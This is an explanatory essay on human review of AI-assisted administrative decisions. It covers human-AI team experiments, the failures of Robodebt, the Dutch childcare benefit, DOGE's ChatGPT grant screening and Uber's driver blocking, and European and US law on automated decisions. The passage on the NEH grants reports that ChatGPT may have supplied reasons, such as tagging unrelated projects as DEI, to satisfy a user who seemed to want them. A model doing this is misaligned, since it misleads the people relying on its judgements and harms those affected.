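At the earlier price of €80 per file, a second opinion on the 270 disagreements costs €21,600, or €720 for each additional correct decision. In the ten datasets, between 20% and 49% of cases needed a tie-breaker. An office can keep its most experienced officers as tie-breakers, and Berger and colleagues found that strong tie-breakers produced the largest gains. The office should also give them some undisputed files, because officers who know that every file is disputed no longer judge in the same way as the people in the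 data.

Having the officer and the model judge independently also has limits. Nobody rechecks the 50 files where both make the same mistake. The procedure depends on people who can judge well unaided. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons, all involving hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time. If daily use of AI weakens officers' skills, their independent judgements become less valuable.

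The best-known evidence that people lose skill when they use AI routinely comes from colonoscopy, and it is disputed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which experienced doctors' rate of finding growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect the rate, and that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. Regular work without AI would be a sensible precaution, and people get this practice automatically when they judge cases independently of the AI.

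### Dividing the task

An office can also give the model and the officer different parts of a file. The model could check dates and add up the rent, while the officer decides whether the family's situation amounts to undue hardship. The 2026 meta-analysis links divided work to better results, but the direct evidence is limited. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 study assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant.

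Xu and colleagues tested a version in which GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, split questions into parts, answered them, passed the parts it was unsure about to people, and assembled the final answer. On difficult questions, this raised accuracy over people working alone by 10 percentage points for factual searches and by 25 points for questions about long texts. On three tests of spotting deception, it brought no gain. The researchers suspect that the model split the task into questions about a conversation's content and left out whether somebody in it was deceiving. Undue hardship may be equally hard to split into parts, because a care bill matters more when the rent is high and the savings are gone.

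Factual subtasks look more promising in benefit offices too. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. Dividing work between an officer and an AI works best if the AI also brings information that the officer lacks. Moehring told MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, that people fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. If an officer and a model have both read the same payslip, their agreement adds little to the evidence of the payslip itself. Moehring suggests training AI to focus on what people are not already looking at.

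### Sending the uncertain files to people

The last arrangement divides the files and not the task. The AI decides where it is confident, and people decide the rest. Agarwal and colleagues compared this with other arrangements in the second stage of their fact-checking experiment:

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's estimate for every statement | 72.3% |
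| AI alone | about 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Referral, which divided the cases between people and the AI, achieved synergy, but giving people the AI's advice on every case did not. Under referral, people judged the statements on which the AI was close to guessing, and they could not overrule it on those where it was confident and usually correct, as they would otherwise have done. Showing people the AI's estimate on the referred statements made no significant difference.

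That advantage may not last. The experiment took place in 2024 with GPT-4o, then a leading model. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They did not run a new experiment to test this, and the original participants were laypeople checking facts that a good model can often find by itself. An officer who can telephone the applicant has more to add, because the call can provide information the model lacks.

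Referral also fails if the AI's confidence doesn't reliably predict its mistakes. Xu and colleagues tried referral with GPT-5-mini on 952 test questions and raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Gor and colleagues found that reported confidence was close to useless when people and AI disagreed. Agarwal and colleagues had better estimates because they adjusted the AI's probabilities using thousands of statements already marked true or false.

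In a benefit office, the files that most need a person's review may never get it. If a program does not use care costs, the mother's night-care bill cannot lower its confidence. The program may predict with high confidence that a household with €2,060 a month will manage, and the office will refuse her automatically. The confidence level reflects only the facts the program uses, so it cannot be used to detect a broken-leg case. An office that relies on referral would also have to send people a random sample of the confident decisions, and every file with a type of evidence that the program does not use.

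### When nobody has the answer key

In nearly all of these studies, researchers mark answers as right or wrong. A specialist can usually establish whether a lesion is cancerous, and anyone can look up where a battle took place on Wikipedia. Some questions in a housing office can also be checked, such as whether a payslip is genuine or whether an officer has counted the same income twice. For those questions, the office can investigate a sample of files thoroughly and count how often each reliance pattern occurs in its own decisions.

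There is no independent answer against which to check whether a hardship is "undue". A panel of senior officers could decide a sample of cases, and its decisions could be treated as correct, but accuracy would then mean agreement with the panel. An officer who overruled the model for a good reason that the panel had not considered would count as wrong. The rearrest data used by Berger and colleagues are closer to a court's work, but they too can be used only to check predictions, not to determine how much risk a court should accept.

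Even when the correct answers are known, the most accurate arrangement may not be the best one, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the model's 150 errors consist of 100 wrongful refusals and 50 wrongful payments, while the weaker team's 158 errors consist of 70 wrongful refusals and 88 wrongful payments. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful payment, the model's errors have a weighted total of 4 × 100 + 50 = 450 and the team's have a total of 4 × 70 + 88 = 368, so the team does less harm despite making more errors.

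The findings about behaviour may carry over better, since people can be overconfident or careless whether or not an answer is disputed, but the balance between the two could change. Agarwal and colleagues' participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and risked nothing by overruling the AI. Officials have stronger reasons to accept a recommendation, as Kentucky's judges seem to have done, because they may have a long queue and have to answer for a decision that goes wrong. People's reluctance to follow the AI in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that officials will resist its recommendations at work.

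An office can measure how often its officers defer to the model without knowing which decisions are correct. On a random share of files, officers would record their own decision before seeing the model's, and the office would count how often they then changed it. If they switched to the model's decision in 95 of every 100 disagreements, they could correct at most 5 of the model's errors in those 100 files.

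## What happens when human review is missing or empty, and what does the law require?

Officers who switch to the model's decision in 95 of every 100 disagreements still sign every letter, so an applicant cannot tell their review from a careful one. In four recent cases, human review was absent or changed nothing, and an organisation harmed hundreds or thousands of people before a court, an inquiry or a regulator stopped it or found fault. The causes differed, and a law requiring a human reviewer would have helped far more in some cases than in others.

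### Robodebt and the averaged income

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered much longer periods, usually a year. When the two sets of records didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, the program spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

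Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. He earns nothing in the other half and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100. (The figures are invented.) He has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging gives him an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, which would cut his benefit by A$450. Over the 13 fortnights of his claim, the program therefore finds a debt of

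13 × 450 = A$5,850

Averaging is reliable only for people with a steady income, and people who claim benefits for part of a year usually don't have one.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging did not fit the social security legislation. Before the scheme, officers who found a mismatch often asked the employer for pay records. Under the scheme, recipients had to get the records themselves, and might need payslips from several years earlier. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

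The main fault was in the rule, because it treated an average as a fact about each fortnight. An officer who saw only the average and the reported income could not have told which was right. A reviewer would have helped only by finding out what the person earned and when, which the scheme had stopped doing. Some members of the appeals tribunal set aside debts that relied on averaging. The department neither appealed against those rulings nor changed its method, so each ruling helped only one applicant.

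### The Dutch childcare benefit and the missing exception

The Dutch tax administration paid parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare, and parents had to pay the rest. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her whole share, the administration reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. Suppose care costs €12,000, the benefit is €10,000, and the parent can document only €1,900 of her €2,000 share. Under this rule she owes €10,000, whereas she would owe about €83 if the administration scaled the benefit to the costs she could prove.

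The Dutch tax administration used a risk score to help choose which applications officials checked. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the system had used applicants' nationality as an indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported a year later that officials who received a high-scoring file were not told the reason for the score. Being selected for a check could harm applicants even though an official still made the decision, because a small gap in the paperwork could lead to a ruinous bill.

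In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Unprecedented Injustice* that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax administration, and the government resigned the following month.

Many of these families did have a human reviewer. The officials who read their files applied the rule as everyone then understood it, and more officials would have done the same. They refused exceptions partly because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, had upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the legislation for years. In October 2019 the court held that the same legislation left room for a proportionate decision, and in 2020 Parliament added a hardship clause.

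### A one-line question about 1,400 grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, teaching and public projects in subjects such as history and literature. In April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, federal judge McMahon (2026) reconstructed how this happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

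President Trump had ordered agencies to end spending on "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff responded by rating each grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable". Two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over on behalf of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office. Neither had previously worked in government or had experience awarding grants.

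Fox gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of grants that staff had marked "not applicable" and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and fit within 120 characters. He did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

ChatGPT answered yes for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, because they would give insight into Jewish thought. It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, with an explanation that mentioned waste management and ended with "#DEI". McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have supplied reasons to satisfy users who seemed to want them. That is possible, but the words "at all" in the question set such a low bar that they alone could have produced many of the same answers. Because staff had already cleared these projects, the question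 could only add grants to the cancellation list.

Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read the applications. Their final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings, so not every cancellation depended on ChatGPT. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, nevertheless writes that DOGE adopted ChatGPT's outputs wholesale as the basis for all of them. The criterion was also loose. An NEH official testified that the two men said they were also looking for grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. About 1,477 grants went on the lists, and only about 40 from the previous administration survived.

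Congress had given authority over the agency's grants to its chair. Michael McDonald, then the acting chair, wrote to Fox on 1 April that DOGE should spare any project whose stated rationale showed no connection with DEI. Nobody had told him that ChatGPT had written the rationales. In the same email he conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation without having read the files, so McDonald could not correct the errors he had noticed. DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters and typed his signature on them.

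McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. These grounds don't depend on the use of AI. Fox had begun with a keyword search for words such as "tribal" and "gay", and cancelling grants on that basis would have raised the same objections. The government argued in its defence that any judgement about a project's viewpoint was ChatGPT's and not its own. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) quotes McMahon's reply that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". Ascher considers the key insight of the ruling to be that an agency that picks the tool, writes the question and adopts the answers is responsible for them.

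The ruling requires the government to withdraw the termination letters but not to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed any use of AI, and produced about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered it to. An individual scholar who had lost a $6,000 stipend and had no lawyer would probably never have learned about the prompt.

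### Uber's deactivated drivers

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software block drivers' accounts. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes the system, which Uber used between 2018 and 2022. The software tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings. It temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, and it could permanently block those whose ratings stayed too low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while they were blocked.

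The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case because more than 170 drivers in France had brought the complaint. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the breach to the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made them. It did not object to the scoring of drivers, or to deactivation as such. A driver who took an odd-looking route because a road was closed had the same claim to a human check as one who had invented the trip, because nobody could tell the two apart without checking.

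Uber disputes the decision and has appealed. The company says its policies include human review (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also denies ever having automated permanent deactivations, according to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026). The disagreement over permanent blocks is largely about whether a person looked at each case before the account closed, which good records would show. The fine may also change. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the same law had been annulled or was under challenge.

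### When European law requires a person

Uber was fined for breaking Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A French law of 1978 had already barred courts from basing any decision that assessed a person's behaviour on automated processing alone. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, sets out the three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision about a person, it must rest "solely" on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a social benefit, for example, has a legal effect. The type of technology does not matter, so an income limit written in code counts as automated processing just as a language model does.

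When the conditions are met, the decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A benefit office would normally need an authorising law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The mother's letter about night care for her disabled son contains health data, which is subject to stricter conditions. The office would need her explicit consent or substantial grounds of public interest before it let a model decide her request alone.

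Most disputes over Article 22 are about the word "solely". In guidelines from 2017, the European data protection authorities require human involvement to be meaningful rather than token, so adding a signature is not enough to avoid the article. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a court could well treat a model's recommendation as the decision if officers almost always follow it, although the ruling sets no percentage for this.

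The person affected also has a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the organisation claims that its method is a trade secret, it must put that claim to an authority or a court rather than simply refuse to explain.

Article 22 may become weaker. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The text would also state that an organisation may automate a decision even when a person could have made it. PPC Land observes that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the proposed law.

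Even in its present form, Article 22 deals much better with Uber's kind of failure than with the others. It would require a person to review a Robodebt case, but the review would achieve little unless the reviewer also sought the missing payslips. It could not have allowed Dutch officials to make an exception that the courts said did not exist. Ordinary administrative law ended Robodebt, because it requires a government that claims a debt to have evidence that the debt exists.

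### Britain's gap between deciding and advising

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened this part of it. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK version. They allow significant automated decisions with safeguards, except where special categories of data such as health are involved. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) lists the safeguards in Article 22C: the rights to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

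These rights don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even when AI strongly influenced the result. Suppose a British housing office refuses two families, following the same program's recommendation. The first family's letter goes out automatically, while an officer reads the second family's file, hesitates and follows the recommendation. Only the first family can use Article 22C, although an error in the program may have decided both cases.

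Huq argues that the gap can be filled by an older duty, which requires decision-makers to ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer it. Lord Diplock applied this test in a House of Lords case from 1976. A newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, had dropped a plan to end selection in its schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry the plan out. He thought the council could not choose pupils for its grammar schools in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords ruled against him. He knew of the threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

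Applied to AI, the duty would cover the program as well as the case. An officer who relies heavily on a recommendation to refuse hardship payments would need some reason to think the program was suitable for hardship cases and reliable enough to use. If the town had tested it only on households without care costs, the officer would learn very little from its advice about the mother.

The duty is not demanding, however. Courts mostly let the authority decide what to investigate. They intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not merely because further inquiry would have been sensible. Huq cites the legal scholar Paul Craig, who doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because information about a system's reliability becomes central once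 an authority relies on that system. A 2019 Court of Appeal ruling supports Huq's view by holding that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. A clause such as "undue hardship" gives an authority wide discretion.

Under either standard, a family in practice has to know that a program advised the officer before it can complain that nobody checked the program. Even McDonald, who ran the agency whose grants DOGE cancelled, did not know that a program had been used.

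### What counts as a reviewer

Newer laws specify in more detail what a reviewer must be able to do. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in employment and public benefits. A system can be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision, according to a legal commentary in National Law Review. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand and critically assess its output, and to disregard, override or reverse it. The Act probably does not cover a program like Robodebt's, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

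The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) summarises rules in California and Colorado that take effect on 1 January 2027. California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in fields such as housing, employment and healthcare. They are part of the state's consumer privacy law, so they bind businesses but not public agencies. Colorado's rules are broader and cover technology that materially influences a consequential decision. Under these rules, someone who receives an adverse decision must get a plain-language description of the technology's role within 30 days and may ask for human review.

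| Law | Does it cover AI that only advises? | What it expects of the human reviewer | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | If the decision draws strongly on the output | More than a token review | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | No, if a person is meaningfully involved | To intervene when the person affected asks | 5 February 2026 |
| California's rules | Only if it substantially replaces human decision-making | To understand and evaluate the output, consider relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | 1 January 2027 |
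| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Yes, if it materially influences the decision | To reconsider an adverse decision, as far as commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk uses | To understand and assess the output, and be able to override it | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

California's test is the most useful of these for finding out what went wrong, even in cases it doesn't govern. McDonald understood some of the rationales well enough to see that they made no sense, but he had no authority in practice. Fox and Cavanaugh had full authority but did not consider the applications. Dutch officials who did not know why a file had a high score could not evaluate the score. If the Dutch authority is right, Uber had no reviewer to apply the test to.

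Colorado's law gives more people a claim to review but weakens that claim with the words "commercially reasonable", which a large company will interpret differently from a person who has lost a flat. The law may also go unenforced for some time. In April 2026, a federal court approved an agreement that bars the state's attorney general from starting enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on a planned challenge. The deadline for filing that challenge is 28 days after Colorado adopts its final regulations. The order leaves the law in place.

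A reviewer can meet all of these descriptions on paper and still approve everything. In draft guidance of March 2025, the Dutch authority said that reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted. But a low rate of overrides doesn't prove that review is empty, because a very accurate program leaves little to correct. An office could test its review by mixing 50 files with known errors into the ordinary work. If officers catch 40 of them, the review has some effect, but if they catch only 3, it has little, whatever powers the officers have. None of the five laws specifies what share of errors reviewers must find.

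### Green's objection, and the person who wants an answer

Green would expect the number to be closer to 3. In the oversight policies he surveyed, lawmakers rarely cited evidence that people can do what the policies require. The official documents that did discuss the evidence mostly warned that people rely too much on algorithms. Green also concludes that requiring a human reviewer can do harm. The requirement makes a poor system look safe enough to adopt, and when the system fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who clicked "approve".

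The humanities case supports the second part of this argument. DOGE put McDonald's name on the letters because a decision by the acting chair looked lawful, and McMahon called his name a fig leaf. The first part is too sweeping. The hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores when they could open the underlying records, and the judge in Dane County set less unnecessary cash bail than following the score would have. But many experiments on people working with AI do support Green, since the reviewers in them often overrule good advice and accept bad advice. A legislature that orders human review without creating the conditions that helped the hotline workers has little reason to expect similar results.

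Green would allow both algorithms and human review, but would require agencies to justify the system as a whole before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task, and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It could not use an algorithm that violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy, regardless of who supervised it. The agency would then publish the justification, and could use the algorithm only after the justification had passed a public, democratic review.

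Requiring a public justification would probably have helped most in Australia. The department would have had to explain how an annual income can show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight, when its own lawyers' advice suggested that it could not. Dutch officials would have had to defend using nationality in the risk score, but the all-or-nothing rule might have remained, since it came from legislation and the courts had approved it. It is less clear that another procedure would have restrained DOGE, which ignored the procedures Congress had already laid down.

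Requiring approval in advance also delays good systems. If the child-protection algorithm that Grimon and Mills tested prevents as many injuries as their trial suggests, then during a two-year wait for approval, children would suffer injuries that the agency could have prevented. An agency could shorten the wait by running a randomised trial under a temporary permit, which would also produce the evidence that Green asks for.

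Approval also does not help someone whose case later goes wrong. However well the department has justified its method, the man with the A$5,850 debt needs a person who will look at his payslips and has the power to cancel the debt. Even a fallible reviewer is someone he can address and who must answer him. Whether he is owed this for moral reasons, apart from any gain in accuracy, is a separate question. Green's proposal leaves room for this kind of review because his criticism concerns the official who supervises an algorithm as it produces its output. A reviewer who hears a later appeal has the applicant's account and documents, and so may have information that neither the program nor the first official had.

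Appeals help only the people who make them. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 1,000 households and 400 of them don't know they can ask for a person. If half of the other 600 ask, and reviewers correct 80% of the mistakes they see, 240 households get their money and 760 do not. If most of the 240 files contain the same false assumption, the office has good reason to reopen the other 760 without waiting for complaints. The Australian department continued averaging even though it had tribunal rulings that could have prompted it to reopen cases in this way.

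## Why keep deliberation with people if AI is more accurate?

Suppose a program decides the appeal against the A$5,850 debt. It uses the man's payslips to work out what he earned each fortnight and cancels the debt, and it makes fewer mistakes than the members of an appeals tribunal. Anyone who still wants a person to decide the appeal needs a reason other than accuracy.

Many governments believe there is a reason to keep people involved. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, China, the EU and the United States among those that have endorsed human review of important automated decisions. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds this puzzling because lawmakers most want a human in the loop where the stakes are highest, yet she sees strong evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. Defenders of human decision-making have four main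 arguments, and some justify much less than a ban on replacing people.

### Questions with no answer to predict

One argument is that some public questions have no right answer until the people concerned decide what they value, so a program's accuracy is no reason to hand it those questions. Schneier (2025), in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, would let a program diagnose a tumour if it is more accurate than a person, because the tumour either is cancerous or isn't. But he thinks no fact settles what immigration policy should be, or whether one neighbour's right to play music outweighs another's right to quiet.

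This argument shows only that accuracy can't settle questions about values, which doesn't rule out settling them by coin toss. The conclusion that people should decide also requires the premise that those who must live under a choice of values have a right to make it, directly or through representatives. Most supporters of democracy would accept this premise.

A reader of Schneier's essay objected that once a society decides how to add up its members' values, there is probably a best answer, which AI could find more easily than people can. But choosing how to add them up is itself difficult. Suppose that the town council can afford one improvement to housing benefit, and three parties with equal numbers of seats rank the options like this:

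| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Higher income limit | Deduction for care costs | More officers |
| B | Deduction for care costs | More officers | Higher income limit |
| C | More officers | Higher income limit | Deduction for care costs |

Two parties prefer the higher limit to the deduction, two prefer the deduction to more officers, and two prefer more officers to the higher limit. Every option loses to another, so the order of the votes decides the result. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. A program given every councillor's ranking would still find no winner. Deliberation might produce one, because a councillor may change her ranking after hearing about the mother's night-care bill, or suggest a new option. AI can help people hold such a discussion, but a forecast of what the council would agree on does not commit anyone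 to it.

This argument applies to few daily decisions. Whether a payslip is genuine, for example, is a question of fact. Once the council has defined hardship and decided how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment, most files raise no new conflict of values. Schneier himself imagines people working out the rules while machines apply them and send the hard cases back. The program would have to recognise those cases, though, and models in the referral experiments were often confident when they were wrong. The argument is therefore a reason for people to decide goals, weights and new kinds of hardship, but not a reason to keep people on routine files.

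### Reasons from somebody who must answer for them

A family that loses its rent allowance will want to know why, and may want to contest the decision. Pasquale (2019) argues in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* that the state owes people reasons they can understand and dispute. Such reasons make the state accountable only if a responsible person gives them and has to explain them when challenged. A program can't take responsibility, so a person must be responsible for the decision.

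Pasquale gives the example of traffic camera fines that a computer deducts from the driver's bank account and that nobody can appeal. No official's bias affects the fine, but he argues that responsibility has merely moved to the people who wrote the code. He accepts some automation, such as a chatbot that issues fishing licences, and he wants software that adds to lawyers' skills instead of replacing them. He puts prison sentences at the other extreme, and says even enthusiasts do not want robots to hand them down.

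A person's signature alone does not meet Pasquale's requirement. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on contested unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents, cutting the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign and issue the draft or, if they disagreed with it, revise it, and the state agency would then investigate the discrepancy. In an eight-hour day, a referee could go from fewer than three rulings to 96. The investigations might well improve the program, but they also give a busy referee a reason to sign. A claimant would then receive reasons signed by a person who might be unable to explain them.

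In *Chief Justice Robots*, a thought experiment from 2019, Volokh asks why it should matter where reasons come from if they are good. He proposes a blind test. A program and, say, ten average judges write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel, perhaps of retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who or what wrote each one. If the program's opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's, the program is good enough to do the job. Volokh compares it with average judges because it would replace them, and he measures persuasion because lawyers disagree about which decisions are correct. For findings of fact, he suggests a test using cases in which the truth is known, for instance because decisive evidence came to light later.

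The program could draft the best opinion it can for every possible result and then compare them:

chosen result = the r in R for which P(M(r)) is highest

Here R is the set of possible results, M(r) is the most persuasive opinion in favour of result r, and P measures how persuasive the panel would find an opinion. If the most persuasive opinion for paying the mother scores 0.7 and the most persuasive one for refusing her scores 0.6, the program pays her and issues the first opinion.

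Volokh accepts that that opinion doesn't describe how the program reached its result, but he replies that human judges often can't say why they believed a witness either, and find their reasons afterwards. A law firm checks a junior lawyer's drafts until it trusts her enough to make her a partner, and he thinks a court could promote a program in the same way. If people want compassion, the panel can look for compassionate judgments, whether or not their author feels any. He also expects public hostility to fade, as it did with in vitro fertilisation, which 26% of Americans polled approved of in 1969 and 60% in 1978.

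Volokh's test is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a program's reasons must be worse than a judge's. It is a weaker answer to Pasquale, because the panel assesses the program's work in general, while the mother wants somebody to answer for the decision in her own case. If she shows that the ruling misread her care bill, a responsible official can admit the error and correct it, and superiors can discipline an official who keeps making it. Volokh treats a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to fair and sound results, so a court could give them up if it found better means. No test can settle the disagreement between Volokh and someone who believes that people deserve an answer from another person, however good the result.

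However, Pasquale's requirement allows more automation than it first seems to. He asks that particular people take responsibility for algorithmic judgements and explain them. A named official could do this for a program's refusals without deciding every case herself, if she had the time to understand the refusals and the authority to reverse them.

Huq also does not demand a human decision in every case. In 2020 he considered several possible grounds for a general right to human decisions by government, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and concluded that none supports such a right. He proposed instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would also address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* considers the question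 of a right to human decisions more pressing now that European law contains one.

Statistical calibration alone would not protect the mother. A program is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the households it gives a 30% risk of hardship do suffer hardship. If 20% of all applicants would suffer hardship, a program that gave every household a 20% risk would be perfectly calibrated, even though it ignored her care bill. A useful right would also have to cover which facts the program uses.

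Even a challenge to a decision might not need a human judge. *Competing Algorithms for Law* proposes that institutions keep untested data in a "lockbox" and use it to compare rival algorithms. A tenants' charity could then try to show that its program predicts hardship better than the office's. Few families could do this alone, and a program that is better on average could still be wrong about a particular family.

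### Officials who can refuse

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning that American missiles were on their way. He disobeyed orders by not passing it on, and the warning turned out to be false. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, use his case to argue that institutions need people who will defy instructions.

In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Michael Livermore extends this argument to government in general. Governments sometimes give hasty, mistaken or tyrannical orders. Officials can make those orders harder to carry out by objecting, delaying or refusing, whereas a program does whatever its controllers tell it to. Replacing officials with programs therefore removes a limit on power, even if every decision becomes more accurate. Some language models refuse certain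 requests, but whoever trains or configures a model can change what it refuses.

Livermore uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms support administration by genuinely human institutions. In an "algoarchy", the places where people could resist have disappeared, and a few people control a much more powerful state. Keeping humans in the loop does not prevent this if they are isolated workers who click "approve". They need to be able to argue with one another and with their superiors. By this standard, the cancellation of the humanities grants was close to an algoarchy, because the agency's acting chair objected to some of the cancellations without any effect.

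The number of people involved matters most for leaks, because one person is enough. Suppose that an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 50 officers, each with an independent 10% chance of telling a journalist. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5%

If three programmers are enough to carry out an order, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%. That chance would be higher if the order needed more officials, so automation makes refusal less likely by reducing the number of people who have to be willing. The difference may be smaller in practice because real officials influence one another.

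But officials can also resist good orders. In 2015 a county clerk in Kentucky refused to issue marriage licences after the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry. Like Petrov, she was defying a command from above. The freedom to bend rules also protects corrupt officials, which is why Albania's government announced that an AI avatar would choose the winners of all its supplier contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year.

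Livermore concedes that automation may be defensible in procurement, but he still sees a drawback. Local officials can use contracts to bring a new community into political life or to build alliances against the governing coalition. An algorithm designed to stop officials from favouring relatives might also prevent this. This part of his argument is weak, since a firm that lost a contract because its owners belonged to the wrong community would have a good case for calling the decision favouritism.

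Whether resistance does more good than harm depends on which orders officials resist. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 orders are harmful, and that officials block 40% of the harmful orders and 10% of the others. They stop 20 harmful orders and 95 useful ones. Their resistance is worthwhile only if a harmful order does more than 4.75 times as much damage as the loss of a useful one. An instruction to use a new form is unlikely to do that much damage, but an order to cut off benefits to the government's opponents could do far more. Livermore's argument is therefore much stronger for policing, detention and the withdrawal of benefits than for routine administration. It is also a reason to protect engineers who might refuse to change the code, since an automated agency may have few other people who could refuse.

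### Institutions that stop practising

Petrov needed knowledge as well as courage, because he had to recognise that the warning was probably wrong. An institution may lose this kind of knowledge if its staff stop making decisions themselves. Hartzog and Silbey argue that the loss is built into the way AI works. By "institutions" they mean the shared norms and values of fields such as law, journalism and higher education, rather than the courts, newspapers, universities and other organisations where people put those norms into practice.

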